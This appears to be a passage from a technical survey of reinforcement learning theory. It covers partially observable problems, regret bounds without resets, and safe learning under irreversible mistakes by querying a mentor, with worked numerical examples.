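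The algorithm explores by looking for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined to give those of every other policy. A random mixture of these policies reaches every hidden state that is easy to reach, although the learner never sees which states it has visited. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum in (OA)^(CL) episodes and similar time, where C is a constant and L is the smaller of ln(HSO/(εγ))/γ⁴ and ln²(HSO/(εγ))/γ².

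For the machine with γ = 0.4, H = 10 and ε = 1, L is about 130, which is longer than the episode, so the method saves nothing. If the light is right 95% of the time, γ is 0.9 and L is about 6. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm with similar running time could learn from polynomially many episodes.

Dobson and colleagues weaken the condition for planning to ρ-decodability, which requires a rule that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least ρ in every state. Guessing "good" when the machine's light is green and "worn" when it is red gives ρ = 0.7, and four such guesses in a row are all wrong less than 1% of the time. The planner does not know which guesses were right, so it tracks the probability that each recent step was the last one guessed correctly. For a fixed ρ, planning takes time of order (AOSH/ε) raised to a power proportional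 to ln(H/ε)/ρ. A linear programme finds the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest γ is NP-hard.

The planner has to know the model, however, and decodability alone does not make learning efficient. A random guess between the lock's two hidden states is right half the time, so the lock has ρ = 1/2, but a learner still needs exponentially many episodes to find the combination.

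### What to do when the observations reveal too little

*Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) studies a learner that receives several independent observations of each hidden state after the episode. If a good machine always shows a green light, a worn one always shows red and an overheated one shows either with equal probability, single lights cannot always distinguish different mixtures of the three states. Pairs of lights from the same state can, because only an overheated machine shows one of each colour.

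Otherwise, the learner can aim for a weaker benchmark, the best policy that uses only the last M steps. Practical systems often work this way, as Uehara, Sekhari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems*. Deep Q-Networks used the last 4 observations for video games, and the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five used windows of 16.

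A learner can have low regret against this benchmark and still miss much of the available reward. Suppose a light at step 1 shows which of two equally likely doors has a reward behind it, and the learner chooses a door at step 10, with no choices in between. A policy that remembers only the last four steps has to guess, so on average it misses the reward in half the episodes. Over a million episodes, the learner could have zero regret against the best four-step policy and still collect about 500,000 fewer rewards than a policy that remembers the light.

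A weaker benchmark also does not remove the need for informative observations. In the hidden lock, the right action depends only on the step, so the best policy needs no memory, and competing with memoryless policies takes as many episodes as competing with all policies. Uehara and colleagues' guarantee for finitely many states still assumes that future observations distinguish the hidden states.

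*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) studies m-step decodable POMDPs, where the last m steps determine the current state exactly, so an agent needs to remember only those steps. For example, one frame of a video game may not show which way a ball is moving, but two frames do. The paper conjectures that the smallest possible number of samples is A^m times a polynomial in H, S, O and A.

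Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, quantify the error from using only a short window of history in problems with discounted rewards and no resets. Their learner acts at random, estimates an MDP whose states are the possible windows, and plans in it. The number of samples needed to reduce the estimation error to ε grows as 1/ε², as in an ordinary MDP. The error from ignoring everything before the window shrinks only if the window gets longer.

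With two states, two actions, transition probabilities of at least 0.1 and observation probabilities of at least 0.3, each additional step in the window lowers the bound on this second error by 6% but multiplies the required data by more than 44. The theorem also requires every transition to be possible, which excludes the machine, because running a worn machine never makes it good.

A learner that plays short-window policies incurs the error from forgetting in every round, so the regret bound in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) contains this error multiplied by the number of rounds. Misspecified features similarly add a term linear in K. The size of the error depends on the problem. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) describes a large benchmark on which a memoryless policy came within 20% of the optimal value in 60% of the problems.

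## Learning without resets, when mistakes may be permanent

The reset at the end of each episode caps the loss from any mistake at H, however little of the state the learner sees. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, a learner that tries each of the 1,000 combinations of step, state and action in a separate episode loses at most 10,000 by doing so, however long the run. Without resets, one bad action can lower the reward at every later step, so trying every combination may be the worst strategy.

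### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". In the starting state the learner chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever.

Suppose the problem has two versions that differ only in which action is good. The learner has no data when it makes its only real decision, so it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both. Over K steps it loses (1−p)(K−1) on average in the version where action 1 is good, and p(K−1) in the other. The larger of these losses is at least (K−1)/2, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one version.

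Caution does not prevent linear regret. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 per step over K steps, while an untried action leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. A learner that first tries it after τ steps loses 0.5τ if the action is good and 0.5(K−τ) if it is bad. These losses add up to 0.5K for any τ, so the larger is at least K/4.

A regret guarantee is possible only if mistakes are reversible, if the definition of regret excludes permanent ones, or if the learner has information that it did not get by trial and error.

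### When the learner can always get back

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Jaksch, Ortner and Auer assume that every state is reachable from every other. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. Their benchmark is ρ⋆, the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy earns. There are no episodes, so K counts steps here, and regret is Kρ⋆ minus the reward collected.

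In the machine example, a good machine takes 2 steps of running on average to wear out, and a worn one needs 1.1 services on average to become good, so D is 2. The best policy runs a good machine and services a worn one. The machine is then good 64% of the time, so ρ⋆ is 0.64. Running the machine all the time earns an average of 0.4 per step.

The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, plays one optimistic policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and then replans. A change of policy can cost about D, because the learner may be far from where the new policy earns its reward. The doubling rule limits the number of changes to about SA·log₂(8K/(SA)), or 1,600 for 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps. With probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most

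34·DS√(AK·ln(K/δ)).

With D = 10 and δ = 5%, this bound falls below K after about 6 billion steps.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound of 0.015√(DSAK). Their hard problem has about S/2 linked pairs of states. One state in each pair gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. Every action leaves the rewarding state with probability 4/D. Every action in the other state leads to the rewarding one with the same probability, except for one action in one pair, whose probability is higher by ε.

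That action raises the average reward by about εD/16. There are about SA/4 candidates, and the learner must try each about 4/(Dε²) times to tell the right one from the others. It therefore cannot find the right one in K steps if ε is about √(SA/(DK)). Its regret is then of order K·εD = √(DSAK).

The time-homogeneous episodic rate H√(SAK) equals √(HSAT), where T = HK is the number of steps. Without resets, the diameter thus takes the place of the horizon, since both limit how much reward a mistake can lose.

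### Long journeys that nobody needs to make

Mistakes can lose little reward even when the diameter D is large. Suppose a service repairs a worn machine only once in 1,000 tries. D is then 1,000, but the best policy leaves the machine worn and earns 0.4 per step. Starting with a good machine adds only 1.2 to the total reward, because it earns an extra 0.6 per step for 2 steps on average. The largest such difference between two starting states is the span of the optimal bias function, sp. It never exceeds D, and the regret lower bound in terms of the span is √(sp·SAK).

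If a worn machine is beyond repair, D is infinite but the span is still 1.2. UCRL2 then keeps servicing the worn machine and loses 0.4 per step, because its set of plausible models always includes one in which a service has a tiny chance of working and a good machine, on which it has little data, never wears out. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports linear regret for several optimistic algorithms on problems with such unreachable states and introduces an optimistic algorithm, TUCRL, that avoids it. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret on these problems without first having linear regret for exponentially many steps.

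Zhang and Ji reached the rate √(sp·SAK) in 2019 with EBF, which has no efficient implementation and needs to know the span. In *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), Boone and Zhang removed both drawbacks with PMEVI-DT, but its burn-in is very long. Zamir, Zurek and Chen shortened the burn-in with FOCUS in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026). The table compares the burn-ins in steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has 20 states, 5 actions and a span of 10.

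| Algorithm | Needs to know the span | Burn-in | Example (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBF | yes | sp⁶S⁴A⁴ + sp⁶S⁶A² + sp³S¹²A³ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| PMEVI-DT | no | sp¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ | 10⁷⁶ |
| FOCUS | yes | sp·S³A | 400,000 |
| FOCUS | no | sp²·S³A | 4 million |

FOCUS uses a variance-based bonus and limits how far any state's estimated value can exceed the lowest one. A learner that knows the span sets this limit to 2sp. Otherwise it uses √(K/(S³A)), which exceeds the span only after sp²·S³A steps. Zamir and colleagues prove that without knowledge of the span, the lower-order term of any regret bound must grow with the square of the span, so part of the extra regret from not knowing it is unavoidable. If transitions are deterministic and the learner knows the span, FOCUS has regret of order sp·SA up to logarithms, or 1,000 in the example, however long it runs.

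### Regret along the learner's own path

Another way to get a guarantee is to compare the learner only with the best it could still do from wherever it is. One such measure is the γ-regret, the sum over all steps of

(1−γ)V^⋆(sₜ) − rₜ,

where sₜ is the state the learner is in, rₜ its reward there, and V^⋆ the optimal discounted value, which the factor 1−γ again puts on a per-step scale. The best possible rate is √(SAK/(1−γ)), and it holds without any assumption about which states are reachable. With 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99, the bound falls below K after 10,000 steps.

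In Heaven or Hell, a learner that ends up in Hell has a γ-regret of less than 1, because no policy can earn anything from there. Its ordinary regret after a million steps is 999,999. The learner counts as successful by γ-regret although it has lost everything it could have earned. Jaksch and colleagues give a simpler case, with γ = 0. A learner that always takes the highest immediate reward then has zero γ-regret, even if it never moves to the states where the best rewards are.

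Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same weakness in some analyses that divide time into episodes without a real reset. These analyses compare the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode, taking its earlier actions as given. An algorithm can have sublinear regret by this measure while falling into every trap it meets, where a trap is a state that makes linear regret unavoidable once entered.

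γ-regret is still useful as a step in a proof. Zamir and colleagues show that if the learner can always get back to any state, except those that no policy can keep returning to, ordinary regret is at most the γ-regret plus (1−γ)·K times the span of V^⋆. With γ = 1−1/K, the added term is at most 2sp. In Heaven or Hell, the optimal values of the two final states differ by 1/(1−γ), so the added term would be K.

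### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues keep the strict definition of regret but let the learner query a mentor at any step, who shows the action they would take in the current state. The benchmark is the total reward the mentor would earn acting alone from the same starting state. The learner never sees its own rewards. Both its regret and its number of queries must be sublinear in K, so that it eventually does nearly as well as the mentor and rarely needs to ask.

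The state space may be infinite, and the learner may never see the same state twice, so the proof assumes local generalisation. If the mentor chose an action in state s′, taking it in a nearby state s leads to almost the same next-state distribution as the mentor's own choice in s. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most L times the distance between s and s′. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. The learner does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones.

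The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of limited complexity, measured by the VC dimension d or a stricter variant. With the ordinary VC dimension, the states must come from distributions that are not too concentrated on any small set.

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional queries.** Standard algorithms can predict the mentor's actions with few mistakes if they see the right answer after every step. The learner instead queries at random in about k of the K steps and trains such an algorithm on those steps only. Its total number of mistakes is then about K/k times the number on the queried steps.
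2. **From few mistakes to little permanent harm.** The learner follows a prediction only if the mentor chose the same action in a recorded state within distance ε. Otherwise it asks and records the answer. A wrong prediction can then change the probability of any outcome by at most Lε, and the total risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The extra queries are limited because only about 1/εⁿ balls of radius ε are needed to cover a bounded region in n dimensions.
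3. **From little harm to high reward.** A deviation can cost the learner at most the reward of all K steps. If the total risk of deviating is at most R, regret is at most (K+1)·R. The total risk must therefore shrink to zero as K grows, whereas ordinary regret only has to grow more slowly than K.

When K = 1 million, n = 2 and L = 1, the theorem sets k = 100,000 and ε = 0.01. If the predictor makes one mistake on the queried steps, it makes about 10 in total, so the risk is at most 0.1 and the regret at most 100,000. If it makes 10 or more mistakes on the queried steps, the bound is no better than the trivial limit K.

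In general, regret and the number of queries both grow like K^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on d, L, how concentrated the states are and how widely they spread. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the dimension n grows.

| Dimension n | Growth of regret and queries | Steps until the average falls to 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K^(3/4) | 10,000 |
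| 2 | K^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 5 | K^(11/12) | 10¹² |
| 10 | K^(21/22) | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as only barely sublinear when n is large. The exponent comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with queries. They note that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, even though all mistakes are reversible in their setting. An initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of queries.

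Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that makes sublinearly many queries to the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty.

### Help when the states are finite

Kosoy assumes finitely many states and a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The learner can delegate an action to the advisor, who then takes it. It uses posterior sampling, but takes the sampled policy's action only if the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, and delegates otherwise. The proof assumes that the advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value, and takes an optimal one with at least some small probability in every state.

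The learner can therefore do much better than its advisor. In a bandit, where no action is dangerous, an advisor who picks actions at random meets the conditions, but always delegating to this advisor gives linear regret. Plaut and colleagues allow any mentor, even a reckless one, though they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and others (2019) let the learner request roll-outs, which show what would happen if it followed a chosen policy from its current state. Their bound contains a parameter for how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that this parameter makes the bound linear in the worst case.

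The table gives only the dependence on K. Kosoy's setting has no fixed number of steps, so K there stands for 1/(1−γ), roughly how far ahead the learner plans.

| Source | States | Regret | Amount of help | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finite | K^(3/4) | K^(1/4) delegated actions | optimal policy |
| Maillard and others | finite | √K | ln K roll-out steps | optimal policy |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinite | K^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | K^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries | mentor |

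Over a million steps, Kosoy's rates give about 32,000 for regret and 32 for delegated actions. The regret bound also grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by 1,000. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner can eventually ask about every state when there are finitely many, but not when no state ever recurs exactly.

### Safety-critical uses and simulators

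Plaut and colleagues consider trial and error fundamentally unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons. A self-driving car, they write, "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". They do not think that training in a laboratory, where all errors are reversible, is enough, because sufficiently general agents will meet unfamiliar situations once deployed. They argue that asking for help suits settings where people already work alongside the system, such as surgery with a surgeon who can take over or driving with a backup driver. They say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it requires a lot of computation and a perfect test of whether a state is familiar, which nobody knows how to build.

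Kosoy makes the narrower objection that learning by fatal mistakes is unacceptable for a spaceship or an operation if a simulation cannot capture all the intricacies of the physical world. If a simulation can capture them, the learner can crash in it any number of times and be reset after each crash.

A simulator that can start from any state can be even more useful than a reset. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) shows that if every state that matters in the long run is reachable, about SA·sp/ε² simulated transitions are enough to find a policy whose average reward per step is within ε of the best. With 20 states, 5 actions, a span of 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 transitions. The paper also studies problems where some mistakes are permanent. In Heaven or Hell, a learner with a simulator can try both actions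 there.

Small errors in a simulator matter more when the real system has no resets. Suppose a policy earns 1 unit of reward per step in simulation, but the real system has an unmodelled 1 in 1,000 chance per step of failing permanently, after which the policy earns nothing. In ten-step episodes with resets, the policy loses an average of about 0.05 units out of 10 per episode. In a single run of 10,000 steps, it earns about 1,000 units on average instead of 10,000.
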